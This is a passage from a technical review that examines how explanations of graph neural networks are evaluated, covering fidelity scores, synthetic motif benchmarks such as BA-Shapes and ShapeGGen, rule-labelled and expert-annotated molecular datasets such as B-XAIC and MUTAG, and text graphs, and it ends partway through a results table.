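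over many random orders. The comparison with random orders is a real improvement over plain fidelity. Both sequences have lost the same number of edges at every step, so the general effect of a shrinking graph largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel completely, because some deletions are stranger than others. In 4-nitroaniline, cutting the bond to the nitro group splits the molecule in two, while cutting one ring bond leaves it connected.

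The researchers ran eight explainers on ten tasks, including regression and predictions about edges, and generated about two million explanations. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, offered the best balance. For node classification, its Pertinence was 0.94 on features and 0.86 on edges, and each explanation took about 0.01 seconds. GNNExplainer scored 0.90 on features but only 0.54 on edges, and GraphMask, which learns which messages between nodes it can erase, scored 0.43 on edges.

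The formula counts ties as failures, so a good order can score below 0.5, and look worse than random, if many deletions leave the output unchanged. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a correction to future work.

Stability doesn't measure whether an explanation is right. Six of the eight explainers scored exactly 1.00 because they contain no randomness, and PageRank would too. The choice of explainers is also limited, because the researchers wanted methods with an open licence that could handle every task and mark both edges and features. This ruled out PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Their library is proprietary, so others can't easily repeat the benchmark.

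No annotations support these measures, even indirectly. Nerini and colleagues cite the measures' agreement with earlier benchmarks, which also found gradient methods to be the most faithful. But most of those benchmarks also rely on deletion, so they could share the same error. On the GInX-Eval datasets, however, gradient methods and Occlusion always beat GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer on ordinary fidelity, but after fine-tuning they scored lowest on every dataset except Benzene. For the reasons above, the result after fine-tuning isn't clearly better. Two scores that need no annotations thus rank the same explainers in opposite orders, and we can't use either score to show that the other is wrong.

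### How far agreement with annotations carries

Fang and colleagues' rankings are the best evidence that scores can replace annotations, and the correlations for robust fidelity are weaker evidence. Together they make it likely that damaging a graph lightly and repeatedly finds a planted motif or a known chemical group more reliably than full deletion does, at least when comparing whole explainers.

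Extending this to other datasets requires the same assumption as explanation accuracy, that the model relies on the annotated part. These experiments don't test that assumption. Fang and colleagues say the annotation may not match the model's decision process exactly, but they consider it informative enough to judge explanations by. That is reasonable for an accurate model on a simple synthetic task. It is less safe on real data with shortcuts, where a faithful score *should* disagree with the annotation and a perfect correlation would be a bad sign.

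The main appeal of replacing annotations with a score based on the model is that the score could detect shortcuts that annotations miss, but the published tests judge these scores by their agreement with annotations. A more relevant test would use models trained to rely on a known shortcut and check whether explanations that mark the shortcut score higher than those that mark the label rule. The dataset would need to record both the shortcut and the label rule, which requires more annotation.

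The case for replacing annotations with better scores is stronger in everyday use. A company choosing an explainer for its own transaction graph can't wait for annotations, and SimOAR or Pertinence will probably serve it better than plain fidelity. But researchers have checked the settings and rankings it would rely on against just a few annotated datasets, if at all. If those annotations are wrong, or the models learned something other than what was annotated, the error carries over to the scores.

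## Can synthetic graphs supply the true explanation?

Much of the evidence for the repaired scores comes from synthetic graphs. The makers of such a dataset decide what determines each label, then build the graphs to match. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* that researchers mostly evaluate explanations of image and text models qualitatively, because true attributions are expensive to obtain. Synthetic graphs avoid the main cost of annotation because the program that builds each graph can also record its explanation, for any number of graphs.

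The program that generates a synthetic dataset records the rule used to assign labels. A trained model may use something else, and on several popular synthetic datasets a model can reach perfect accuracy without detecting the planted motif.

### Planting a house

The standard example is BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues introduced with GNNExplainer. They start with a random base graph of 300 nodes, grown by the Barabási-Albert (BA) method, in which each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections. They then attach 80 houses to random nodes of the base graph and add some random edges as noise. Each house is a square with a triangular roof, made of five nodes and six edges, so the whole graph has 700 nodes.

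Each node is labelled as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base graph. The nodes carry no useful features, so the GNN must predict each label from the connections alone. For every node in a house, the annotated explanation is that house, and an explainer does well if it marks its six edges.

Tree-Cycles is built the same way, with a balanced binary tree as the base and six-node cycles as the motifs. BA-2Motifs, from Luo and colleagues' paper on PGExplainer, is for graph classification. Each of its small graphs has a random base with either a house or a five-node cycle attached, and the motif determines the label. According to Chaszczewicz, the papers that introduced PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX all used Ying and colleagues' datasets or close variants, so a flaw in how these datasets are built affects much of the early evidence on explainers.

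Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that the recipe has five flaws. One is the default class described earlier, where the model detects only one of the two motifs. The others are redundant evidence, explanations that a trivial method can find, poorly trained models, and architectures that use other parts of the graph.

### The label needs less than the whole house

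Redundant evidence is easy to see in BA-2Motifs, because we can reconstruct how its graphs are built. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, report that the average number of neighbours per node is exactly 2.00 in every graph with a cycle and 2.08 in every graph with a house. A house has one more edge than a five-node cycle, which raises the average by $2/n$ in a graph with $n$ nodes, so $2/n=0.08$ and $n=25$. With an average of 2.00, a graph with a cycle has 25 edges. Five form the cycle and one attaches it, which leaves 19 edges for the 20 base nodes. A connected graph with 20 nodes and 19 edges is a tree, so the base graph contains no cycles.

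It follows that a triangle anywhere in the graph must be the roof of a house, and a square must be the body of one. Entropy expresses how much the label still depends on the rest of the motif. If $Y$ is the label and $S$ records whether the graph contains a certain shape, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(Y\mid S)=-\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{y}P(y\mid s)\log_2 P(y\mid s)$$

With two classes of equal size, the uncertainty about a graph's class is 1 bit before we look at the graph. The table lists the uncertainty that remains after we check for each part of the house, and the overlap score an explainer would get for marking that part.

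| Marked part of the house | Edges | Uncertainty left | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole house | 6 | 0 bits | 1.00 |
| Outline, without the beam under the roof | 5 | 1 bit | 0.83 |
| Square | 4 | 0 bits | 0.67 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

The triangle and the square each predict the label as well as the whole house does, yet they lose a half and a third of the score, respectively. The outline of the house is a five-node cycle, which is the motif of the other class. Every graph in the dataset therefore contains such a cycle, and finding one doesn't help predict the label. The outline still scores 0.83, more than the triangle or the square.

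BA-Shapes has a similar problem, though its base graph is not a tree. If we ignore the attaching and random edges, each house has one top node, two middles and two bottoms, so the labels of its nodes have an entropy of 1.52 bits. Knowing a node's number of neighbours reduces this to 0.55 bits, because only middles have three. Knowing whether the neighbours are connected to each other removes the rest, since a top node's two neighbours are connected and a bottom node's are not. For a top node, all of this information is in the three edges of the roof. A model that learned to check only the roof would classify the top node correctly, but an explainer that faithfully marked the roof would have a recall of 0.5.

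The tests of robust fidelity in the previous section counted every missing edge of a motif as an error, so a score that correctly accepted the triangle would have performed worse on them.

Two correct explanations can also have nothing in common, as with the two nitro groups earlier. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021), which introduces an explainer of that name, gives an example with four nodes, each with a single number between −2 and 3. The model predicts class 1 if the four numbers add up to at least zero. Suppose that all four are 2 (my choice of values). Any two nodes then guarantee the prediction, because they contribute 4 and the other two can subtract at most 4. The first pair and the second pair are each a complete explanation, but the second has no overlap with an annotation that lists only the first. Funke and colleagues also found non-overlapping explanations of single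 predictions on real networks.

### Explanations that anyone could find, and models that learned little

The opposite error is giving a high score to a trivial explainer. In BA-Shapes, for example, a house can be attached to the base graph by one of its bottom corners. From the top node of that house, the two middle nodes are one step away, the two bottom nodes are two steps away, and the base graph begins at three steps. An explainer that marks the four nodes nearest the top node therefore gets the house exactly right without running the model. This is why PageRank could come first on planted motifs in Amara and colleagues' comparison.

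A weak model causes a different kind of error. Suppose a GNN on BA-Shapes has only learned to tell houses from the base graph, and labels every node in a house "middle". It is right about the 300 base nodes and the 160 middle nodes, so its accuracy is 66%. It labels the middle nodes correctly without using their position in the house, so a faithful explainer may mark almost anything that distinguishes houses from the base. Researchers sometimes explain only correct predictions to avoid such problems, but here that filter would keep all 160 middle nodes.

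High accuracy does not guarantee that a model relies on the annotated explanation either. In Tree-Cycles, a tree node normally has one neighbour (if it is a leaf) or three, while five of the six nodes in each cycle have two. A model can therefore get most labels right by counting neighbours, which takes one round of message passing and does not require tracing the cycle. Apart from errors caused by random edges, this method mislabels only the root, leaves with a cycle attached, and the one node in each cycle that joins it to the tree. The annotation would still list all six edges of the cycle as the explanation.

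### Models that count edges instead

Fontanesi and colleagues found a model with perfect accuracy that seems to have ignored the motif. They trained three architectures on BA-2Motifs and three other synthetic datasets. GIN and GC are convolutional, so each round of message passing has its own trained layer. GESN is recursive, so it repeats one layer, whose weights stay at their initial values, and only the final prediction step is trained. All three models classified every graph correctly in training, validation and testing.

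They could have done so in two ways, because average degree (the average number of neighbours) separates the classes on three of the four datasets. On BA-2Motifs, any threshold between 2.00 and 2.08 works. On BA2grid, where one class has a 3×3 grid and the other has no motif, the gap runs from 1.93 to 2.20. On GridHouse the gap is narrow, from 2.30 to 2.34, but the classes still don't overlap.

Fontanesi and colleagues checked which rule each model had learned by comparing its explanations with two references: the planted motif, and the set of nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average. They used the same overlap score as Longa and colleagues, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CAM, one of the two explainers in the table, scores each node by its contribution to the output. These are the results on BA-2Motifs.

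| Model | Integrated Gradients: motif | Integrated Gradients: high-degree nodes | CAM: motif | CAM: high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

With only the motif as a reference, CAM seems to work less well on GESN than on GIN. With the second reference, CAM's score on GESN is perfect. The score for the same explanations therefore depends on which rule we assume the model learned.

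The fourth dataset, HouseColors, supports this reading. Its label depends on the colour of the houses, and average degree covers the same range in both classes, so counting edges doesn't help. Both explainers matched the houses closely on all three models, scoring at least 0.947.

The results are less clear for the convolutional models. Fontanesi and colleagues say that GIN and GC relied on the motifs, but on BA-2Motifs both explainers' explanations of GC matched the high-degree nodes slightly better than the motifs. On BA2grid and GridHouse, Integrated Gradients' explanations of GIN also matched the high-degree nodes perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the GIN result to the explainer, which uses gradients with respect to node features. Those features are meaningless in these datasets, so the explainer may favour well-connected nodes whatever the model does. If so, its perfect scores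 on GESN are weaker evidence too, and the argument depends mainly on the CAM results.

A simple, direct way to test whether a model counts edges or detects houses is to add one edge to the base of a graph with a cycle, without creating a triangle or square. The average degree rises to 2.08, but the graph still has no house, so the prediction should change only if the model is counting edges.

### Three replacement benchmarks

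Faber and colleagues titled their paper *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, but they still saw a use for comparing explanations with a known truth. According to Chaszczewicz, they considered deletion tests on real data improper and recommended synthetic graphs with better label rules. Their published code names three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, and uses the saturation benchmark for an experiment on negative evidence. The following examples are simplified versions of such tasks, not the benchmarks' exact specifications.

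In an infection graph, suppose a person's label is the number of steps to the nearest infected person. Anna is infected, and the only route from her to David goes through Ben and Carla, so David's label is 3. Removing any of the three edges on this route would change the correct label, so the explanation needs all of them. Marking all of David's immediate contacts would include irrelevant people. The explanation is still slightly incomplete, because the label also depends on there being no shorter route, and an explainer can't mark a missing edge.

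In a community task, the model predicts which group a node belongs to, in a graph where members of a group connect mostly to one another. Only the node's edges to its own group support the prediction, so an explainer that marks every nearby edge fails to separate the supporting edges from the rest.

Negative evidence is evidence against the predicted class. Suppose a node's label is the most common colour among its neighbours, and one node has five red neighbours and three blue ones. The model should predict red, and each blue neighbour should make it less confident. A good explainer would report that the red edges support the prediction and the blue edges count against it. Sensitivity analysis, as Baldassarre and Azizpour used it, squares the gradient and so loses the sign.

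Faber and colleagues tested several gradient-based methods along with GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which were designed specifically for graphs. Chaszczewicz reports that the gradient-based methods gave "mixed results", with none doing well on all three benchmarks, and that GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer performed poorly. Ying and colleagues had presented GNNExplainer as a success on the older datasets. The difference may come partly from the models and settings, but it suggests that the good results on planted houses made GNNExplainer look more capable than it was.

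### A generator with many settings

ShapeGGen, the generator in Agarwal and colleagues' software library, is a more ambitious attempt to follow this advice. It makes graphs for node classification and lets users choose the motif, number of classes, graph size and much else. The main dataset, SG-Base, is built as follows.

1. Create 1,200 small subgraphs, each starting from one house. Add about six extra nodes to each, joined to the house by single edges, with a preference for its better-connected nodes.
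2. Connect the subgraphs to one another at random, but reject any edge that would leave a node with more than two houses in its immediate neighbourhood. Keep the largest connected piece, which has over 10,000 nodes.
3. Label each node by the number of houses that include at least one of its neighbours, minus one. Every node has one or two, so the labels are 0 and 1.
4. Give each node 11 features. Four of them correlate with its label and most of the rest are noise.
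5. Record the explanation. It consists of the four informative features, plus all nodes and edges of houses within three steps, the distance that a three-layer GNN can see.

Agarwal and colleagues say that these explanations are unique and avoid the problems of redundancy, weak predictors and trivial answers, but the construction only partly supports this claim.

The annotation can include nodes that don't affect the label. Suppose a node belongs to one house and has no neighbours in any other, so its label is 0. If a second house begins two steps away, three or four of its nodes lie within three steps of the first node, and the annotation includes them too. An explainer that marks exactly the five nodes of the relevant house then has a Jaccard overlap with the annotation of at most 5/8, or 0.63.

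The motif also still contains redundant structure. Because the extra nodes have only one edge each, a subgraph's only triangle and only square are in its house, so a model can usually recognise the house from the triangle alone, as in BA-2Motifs. A model may also be able to predict the label without the house, since step 4 derives four features from the label. If it relies on those features, the structural annotation is the wrong reference for its explanation.

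Random marking, a trivial answer, was far less accurate than SubgraphX on SG-Base, but its score of 0.148 beat Integrated Gradients (0.142), PGM-Explainer (0.133) and GNNExplainer (0.102). It was the only baseline, though, whereas Faber and colleagues were concerned about nearest neighbours and PageRank. A method that marks nearby nodes would have an advantage when the label depends on houses one step away. A generator also can't guarantee a strong predictor, because that depends on the model's training.

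Agarwal and colleagues compared SG-Base, which contains house motifs, with a version that has triangles instead. They report that explanations were about 60% less unfaithful with triangles, and conclude that existing explainers fail when the annotated explanation is large. Larger explanations are plausibly harder to recover because there is more to find, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The paper gives an average unfaithfulness of 0.75 for the eight explainers on large explanations, whereas its table of results for SG-Base averages 0.48. The datasets also differ in more than the motif, since the triangle version has slightly larger subgraphs and a weaker signal in the node features. The explainers always marked the top 25% of nodes, and this fixed limit is more likely to cut off part of a house than part of a triangle, so it could account for some of the reported failure.

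They also found that explanations were about 56% more faithful when neighbouring nodes had similar features than when they had different ones. In earlier graphs with annotated explanations, neighbouring nodes always had similar features, so this comparison was impossible without a generator. On node features, the best explainer was only 0.001 better than random marking.

An experiment with ShapeGGen shows how easily knowledge of the label rule can be mistaken for knowledge of the model. ShapeGGen can add a feature that stands for a protected attribute, such as gender or race. In the "strongly unfair" version, the feature disagrees with the node's label three times out of four, which makes it informative about the label. Agarwal and colleagues flipped the feature and found that most explainers returned nearly the same explanation. They count this as a failure to capture the unfairness, but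 the explanations should have stayed the same if the model ignored the protected feature. It could have done so, because the label rule doesn't use that feature and the model had the houses and four other informative features to work with. Measuring the model's unfairness requires a test on the trained model, because the generator controls only the unfairness of the data.

### From planted graphs to real ones

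A known label rule is still useful. Azzolin and colleagues knew for certain that the green and violet nodes in RBGV were not the reason for any label, because they wrote the rule. On a real dataset, someone might have mistaken a green node for a newly discovered reason for the label. Poor results on synthetic graphs can also be informative. If a separate test shows that a model relies on the planted house, and an explainer can't find the house in a simple graph that contains little else, there is little reason to trust that explainer on a molecule.

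Success in finding the planted motif is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the motif, as Rathee and colleagues warn, and a trivial method may find it just as well. Few of the comparisons described so far checked for both possibilities.

An explanation method that does well in a fair test on synthetic graphs may not do well on other data. ShapeGGen imitates one property of real networks quite well. A few of its nodes have very many connections and most have few, as in the two credit datasets that Agarwal and colleagues compare it with. But the labels in those datasets record whether people are good credit risks or default on their payments. Unlike ShapeGGen's labels, these presumably don't depend on the number of house-shaped groups next to a node, so the correct explanations can differ even though the patterns of connections are similar.

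Explainer rankings change between datasets, as they did between Agarwal and colleagues' synthetic graphs and their molecules. Chaszczewicz lists further reversals. Yuan and colleagues found SubgraphX clearly best on their real datasets, but a 2022 study of malware analysis favoured gradient-based methods. Amara and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but when they tried it on a new dataset, the best method was one the tree did not recommend for any purpose.

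It is also unclear whether explainers perform better on synthetic graphs overall. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explanations are more faithful on synthetic graphs than on real ones. In their tables, however, the eight explainers average an unfaithfulness of 0.48 on the synthetic SG-Base, which is worse than their 0.40 on Benzene and 0.36 on Fluoride-Carbonyl. They do worse only on Mutag (0.57).

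More recent work has not settled the question. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) notes that comparisons of explainers still give mixed results, and that many explainers struggle with more complex architectures and tasks. Some researchers, such as Nerini et al. (2025) in *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, now want reference explanations that reflect the model's behaviour. Others want more realistic graphs. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) criticises the reliance on artificial datasets and simplified tasks, and takes its graphs from real molecules.

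## Can real molecules and texts supply the true explanation?

Annotated explanations for real data come from three sources. A chemical rule can define the label. For example, if a molecule is labelled positive when it contains a benzene ring, the ring is the explanation. Experts may know which chemical groups tend to cause a measured property, such as toxicity. Readers can mark the passages of a text that led them to a judgement. Only the rule determines what the correct label depends on. An expert's theory of the label can be incomplete, and a marked passage records one person's reasons.

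### Molecules labelled by a rule

Benzene and Fluoride-Carbonyl, two of the datasets on which Agarwal and colleagues compared explainers, contain real molecules with artificial labels. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) made their own Benzene set by taking 50,000 molecules from ZINC15, a database of compounds, and running a program that searches each one for a benzene ring. Molecules with a ring became the positives, and the same number without one became the negatives. The search also returns the matching atoms, so the annotation takes no extra work.

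Under the rule for Fluoride-Carbonyl, a molecule is positive if it contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl. A molecule with a fluoride but no carbonyl is negative because the carbonyl is missing, so no atom in it is the reason for its label. A molecule with two fluorides and one carbonyl has two valid explanations, each made up of one fluoride and the carbonyl.

Chemists had built such datasets before. *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models* (2021), which concerns models that predict a compound's activity from its structure, describes 16 sets in which Boolean operators combine several patterns. It lists two limitations of these sets: the property always depends only on local chemical context, and none covers regression. In a later study by the same researchers on similar sets, Integrated Gradients and CAM did consistently well, while GradInput (another name for Input×Gradient) did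 poorly. Rao and colleagues, however, found that GradInput and Integrated Gradients did best. So knowing the label rule for certain doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of explainers.

### Seven rules in one dataset

B-XAIC is the largest attempt to get annotations from rules. It contains 50,000 molecules sampled from ChEMBL, a public database of 2.5 million drug-like molecules. Duplicates and invalid entries were removed before sampling, and the sampling weights favour rare classes. The average molecule has about 35 atoms. Each molecule has a label for each of seven tasks, and the dataset lists the atoms and bonds that explain each label.

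An indole is a benzene ring fused to a five-atom ring that contains a nitrogen. PAINS are patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening, and B-XAIC uses a published list of 480. A "null" explanation means no atom matters more than any other, as when the task is to detect boron and the molecule has none. The last column shows how well a GIN model learned each task, measured by the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averaged over the two classes.

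| Task: does the molecule have… | Positive | Null explanation | Atoms in the annotated part | GIN's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a boron atom? | 2.2% | 97.8% | 4.1% | 99.5% |
| a phosphorus atom? | 13.2% | 86.8% | 4.3% | 99.9% |
| a halogen atom? | 55.9% | 44.1% | 6.0% | 99.9% |
| an indole? | 36.8% | 63.2% | 31.3% | 98.2% |
| a PAINS pattern? | 32.9% | 67.1% | 34.1% | 91.9% |
| more than four rings? | 30.1% | 1.3% | 64.0% | 99.5% |
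| a ring of more than six atoms? | 5.7% | 94.3% | 27.1% | 70.0% |

Even with a known rule, someone has to decide what to annotate. Most molecules with four rings or fewer still have an annotated part, presumably the rings that a model would have to count. In the first version of *B-XAIC Dataset*, only about 1% of molecules had a null explanation for the large-ring task, and the annotated part covered half of the atoms. In the revision, 94% have a null explanation. The labels follow the same rule in both versions, and both annotations are defensible, because a model needs information about the small rings to rule out a large one, but a person would find nothing to point at.

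**Two scores.** Where there is an annotated part, B-XAIC uses the AUROC, the same overlap score that Longa and colleagues used, with 0.5 as chance level. Where the explanation is null, a good explainer should treat all atoms alike, so the test looks for outliers. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the importance values, an explanation passes only if every atom lies between

$$Q_1-1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\quad\text{and}\quad Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

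If the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.20, for example, one atom with a value of 0.36 is enough for the molecule to fail. Separating the two cases improves on the older molecular datasets, which never tested whether an explainer marks something when there is nothing to mark.

However, the outlier rule can pass an explanation that marks many irrelevant atoms. Suppose an explainer gives some atoms 1 and the rest 0 in a molecule with 34 atoms. If it marks eight, both quartiles are 0, so every marked atom is an outlier and the explanation fails. If it marks ten, the quartiles are 0 and 1 and the limits are −1.5 and 2.5, so no atom is an outlier and the explanation passes, although the ten marked atoms are irrelevant. *B-XAIC Dataset* discusses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, as a complement to the rule.

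The paper tests 16 explainers on several models and focuses on GIN, the most accurate model. These are some of the scores for atoms, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Explainer | Null: share without outliers | Annotated part: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FlowX | 0.70 | 0.77 |
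| PGM-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| FastDnX | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Gradient methods are best at finding a pattern that is there, but they often highlight something when there is none. According to the paper, this happens because the output stays unevenly sensitive to the atoms even when none is relevant. PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX hardly ever fail the null test. Both were designed to return a yes-or-no selection of nodes, so some of their success may come from the gap in the outlier rule.

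Bonds were harder than atoms. PGExplainer had the best AUROC on bonds, 0.72, but passed the null test for only 2% of molecules. Deconvolution passed it for 79% of molecules on atoms and 38% on bonds, so it can highlight a bond in a molecule where it highlights no atoms. In the first version of the paper, PGExplainer's AUROC on bonds was 0.37, worse than chance. The new annotation for large rings can't account for the whole change because it affects only one of the four bond tasks, so the implementation or its settings must matter a great deal.

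The scores are a valid measure of the explainers only if GIN relies on the annotated atoms. To check this, the researchers replaced those atoms with carbon and kept the original labels. The F1 score fell from over 99% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, and from 99% to 9% for indole. For PAINS it fell from 94% to 40%, so the model still recognised many positives without the annotated atoms. GIN also did well on molecules from another database, and on random combinations of atoms that chemists would not consider molecules.

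This is more checking than most benchmarks get, and it is convincing for single atoms. It is weaker for indole because eight of the nine non-hydrogen atoms are already carbon, so the replacement changes only the nitrogen. The test shows that the model's prediction depends on the nitrogen, but the annotation lists all nine atoms.

There is little reason to trust the explanation scores for large rings. The paper reports a weighted F1 of 93% for GIN and calls its performance near-perfect. But only 5.7% of the molecules are positive, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 91.6%. The two reported averages imply an F1 of roughly 44% on the molecules that have a large ring, so an explainer that fails to find the ring may be describing this model correctly.

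Across models, explanation scores on the structural tasks rise with predictive performance. The correlation is 0.93 for counting rings and 0.80 for indole, but close to zero for boron. When the researchers scored only the molecules that GIN classified correctly, the results barely changed. They acknowledge that these findings don't guarantee that the model relies only on the intended part.

The B-XAIC paper describes its benchmark as a unit test, because an explainer that can't find a boron atom isn't ready to explain toxicity predictions. That seems right, and the benchmark works well as such a test. But chemists can find boron without a GNN, and the properties that do require one have no simple rule to supply the true explanation.

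### What chemists know about mutagens

MUTAG, with its marked NH₂ and NO₂ groups, is the usual example of a dataset that has both a measured property and an annotation. *Enhancing property and activity prediction and interpretation using multiple molecular graph representations* (2024) uses datasets with a predefined rule to evaluate explanations quantitatively, and datasets with reported structural patterns to compare what a model learned with background knowledge.

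Papers use the name MUTAG both for a set of 188 compounds and for larger collections, such as the 1,768 molecules in Agarwal and colleagues' library. The 188 are nitro compounds from a 1991 paper by Debnath and colleagues, *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*. If both the mutagens and the harmless compounds contain a nitro group, a model can't distinguish them by its presence alone and must also use something else to get the labels right.

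The rest of that title names two candidates, hydrophobicity (roughly, how strongly a molecule avoids water) and the energies of its molecular orbitals. Both depend on the whole molecule. A ring, a chain and a nitro group can all affect hydrophobicity, so no small set of atoms can be singled out as the explanation. *B-XAIC Dataset* argues more generally that measured labels such as MUTAG's may depend on subtler factors than the known patterns, so nobody can assign the explanation with certainty.

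In larger collections, some molecules have neither NH₂ nor NO₂, so annotating these groups is more informative, but still incomplete. Rao and colleagues annotated 6,506 compounds with measured mutagenicity using a published list of 46 structural alerts, which are fragments associated with toxicity. NH₂ and NO₂ cover only some of these alerts. The presence of an alert also doesn't prove that a molecule is toxic, since the rest of the molecule can make the fragment harmless.

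An explainer can therefore score badly on such a set without being wrong. It may have marked a cause of mutation that isn't on the list, or a ring that the model uses to estimate hydrophobicity. Hardly any explainer beat random marking on Agarwal and colleagues' Mutag set, and we can't tell from the annotation whether the explainers failed or marked something valid that isn't annotated.

### Three levels of difficulty

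Rao and colleagues arranged six datasets by how hard the explanation should be to find.

| Level | Dataset | Compounds | Annotated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern | 3MR | 3,152 | three-atom ring |
| One pattern | Benzene | 12,000 | benzene ring |
| Many patterns | Mutagenicity | 6,506 | any of 46 alerts |
| Many patterns | Liver | 587 | any of 12 alerts for liver injury |
| Similar pairs | hERG | 6,993 | the atoms that differ |
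| Similar pairs | CYP450 | 9,122 | the atoms that differ |

They trained four GNNs on each and ran six explainers. On the single patterns, the models predicted the label almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.989), and every explainer clearly beat random marking. On mutagenicity, the models reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87, and the explanations still beat random marking.

The liver results show that a high explanation score can be misleading. The explanations' agreement with the annotated alerts was between 0.84 and 0.94, and Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned the implicit relationship between structure and toxicity. But the models' accuracy at predicting toxicity was only 0.38 to 0.43. With three classes, a model that always answered "possibly toxic to the liver" would have an accuracy of 0.39 (230 of the 587 compounds). Models that hardly improve on a constant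 answer can't have learned much about liver alerts. Rao and colleagues themselves say that explanations of a model that predicts poorly deserve little trust.

In the journal version of the study, Rao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) report on five benchmarks, two synthetic and three experimental, and add a comparison between the explainers and seven medicinal chemists of different experience levels. They conclude that explainers can give chemists reliable and informative answers about which substructures matter. Adding the substructures that explainers had found to classical fingerprints, which list the fragments in a molecule, also improved predictions of molecular properties. The gain grew with the amount of training data.

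This comparison matters because studies of graph explanations otherwise almost never involve people with the right training. But seven chemists is a small sample, and they aren't an independent check on the alerts. Experts drew up the alerts by hand, and a chemist who has learned the same warning signs will tend to mark the same groups. Agreement therefore shows that the annotation reflects current knowledge, which may be wrong about a particular compound. The improved predictions are perhaps more interesting, because a substructure that helps predict measurements has some support independent of anyone's opinion.

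### Pairs of similar molecules

Medicinal chemists often find pairs of nearly identical compounds that behave very differently, called activity cliffs or property cliffs. These pairs can be used to get annotations from measurements, because whatever differs between the two molecules must be related to the difference in behaviour.

For hERG, an ion channel in the heart that drugs should not block, Rao and colleagues looked for pairs of molecules that differ by one local change and more than a hundredfold in potency. A hundredfold change is a difference of 2 in pIC50, the negative logarithm of the concentration that blocks half of the activity. A program finds the pairs and records the atoms that differ. For CYP450, a family of enzymes that break down drugs, the data only show whether each compound is active. Rao and colleagues put all the cliff pairs in the test set so the models could not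 memorise them.

Most explainers failed on these pairs, though Integrated Gradients and GradInput did relatively well. The models themselves also predicted poorly. On CYP450 the best AUROC was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and on hERG the typical error was at least 1.23 pIC50 units, or a factor of 17 in potency. If a model doesn't predict that two compounds differ, a faithful explainer need not mark the difference.

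Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, also worked with pairs of compounds. On an earlier benchmark of this kind, explanations of GNNs had agreed only partly with the predefined colouring of the atoms. To improve this agreement, Amara and colleagues kept the same explainers but trained the GNN to take account of the core that two compounds share. This again suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the models.

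The annotation also explains less than it seems to, because it covers only the difference between two compounds. Suppose one compound has a chlorine atom, the other doesn't, and the first is a hundred times more potent. The chlorine explains the difference in potency, but it may do nothing without the rest of the molecule, which the annotation leaves out because both compounds have it. The weaker compound may have nothing to mark, since the relevant atom is the one it lacks. Cliffs are good annotations for explaining why one compound is more active than another, but the usual explainers process one molecule at a time.

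### Sentences as graphs

Annotating text doesn't require a chemist, because anyone who can read a film review can say which words make it negative. Two sets of graphs use this in different ways.

Graph-SST2, a dataset from Yuan and colleagues' survey, represents sentences as graphs, using a parser to connect grammatically related words. It labels each sentence only as positive or negative, with no annotated explanation, so readers have to supply their own.

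Rathee and colleagues took the extra step in BAGEL. They started with film reviews from ERASER, a collection of texts that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019, in which human annotators had marked the passages that justify each review's label. These passages are called human rationales. The conversion into graphs works like this:

1. Delete common words such as "the" and "a".
2. Make each remaining word a node, with a pre-trained word vector as its features.
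3. Slide a window of three words along the text and connect all the words inside it.
4. Compare the explainer's scores for the nodes with the words in the marked passages.

The 2,000 graphs have on average about 501 nodes and 1,997 edges, which is almost exactly the number of edges that results if every word connects in both directions to the next two. The graph therefore loses some of the word order. "Sequel beats original" and "original beats sequel" become the same triangle, although they are opposite verdicts in a review of a sequel. A person who marked this passage would have relied on word order that is missing from the GNN's input. The annotators also marked words, not the connections between them, so the dataset has no reference for edges. GNNExplainer scores edges, so Rathee and colleagues had to split each edge's score between its two words.

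They evaluated the same explainers in two ways. To measure faithfulness, they averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness (single-input Fidelity- and Fidelity+) over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. To measure agreement with the human rationales, they used the area under the precision-recall curve and a macro-F1 score. The table shows the results for six explainers on a GCN.

| Explainer | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Match with people: area | Match with people: F1 |
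|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| GradInput | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
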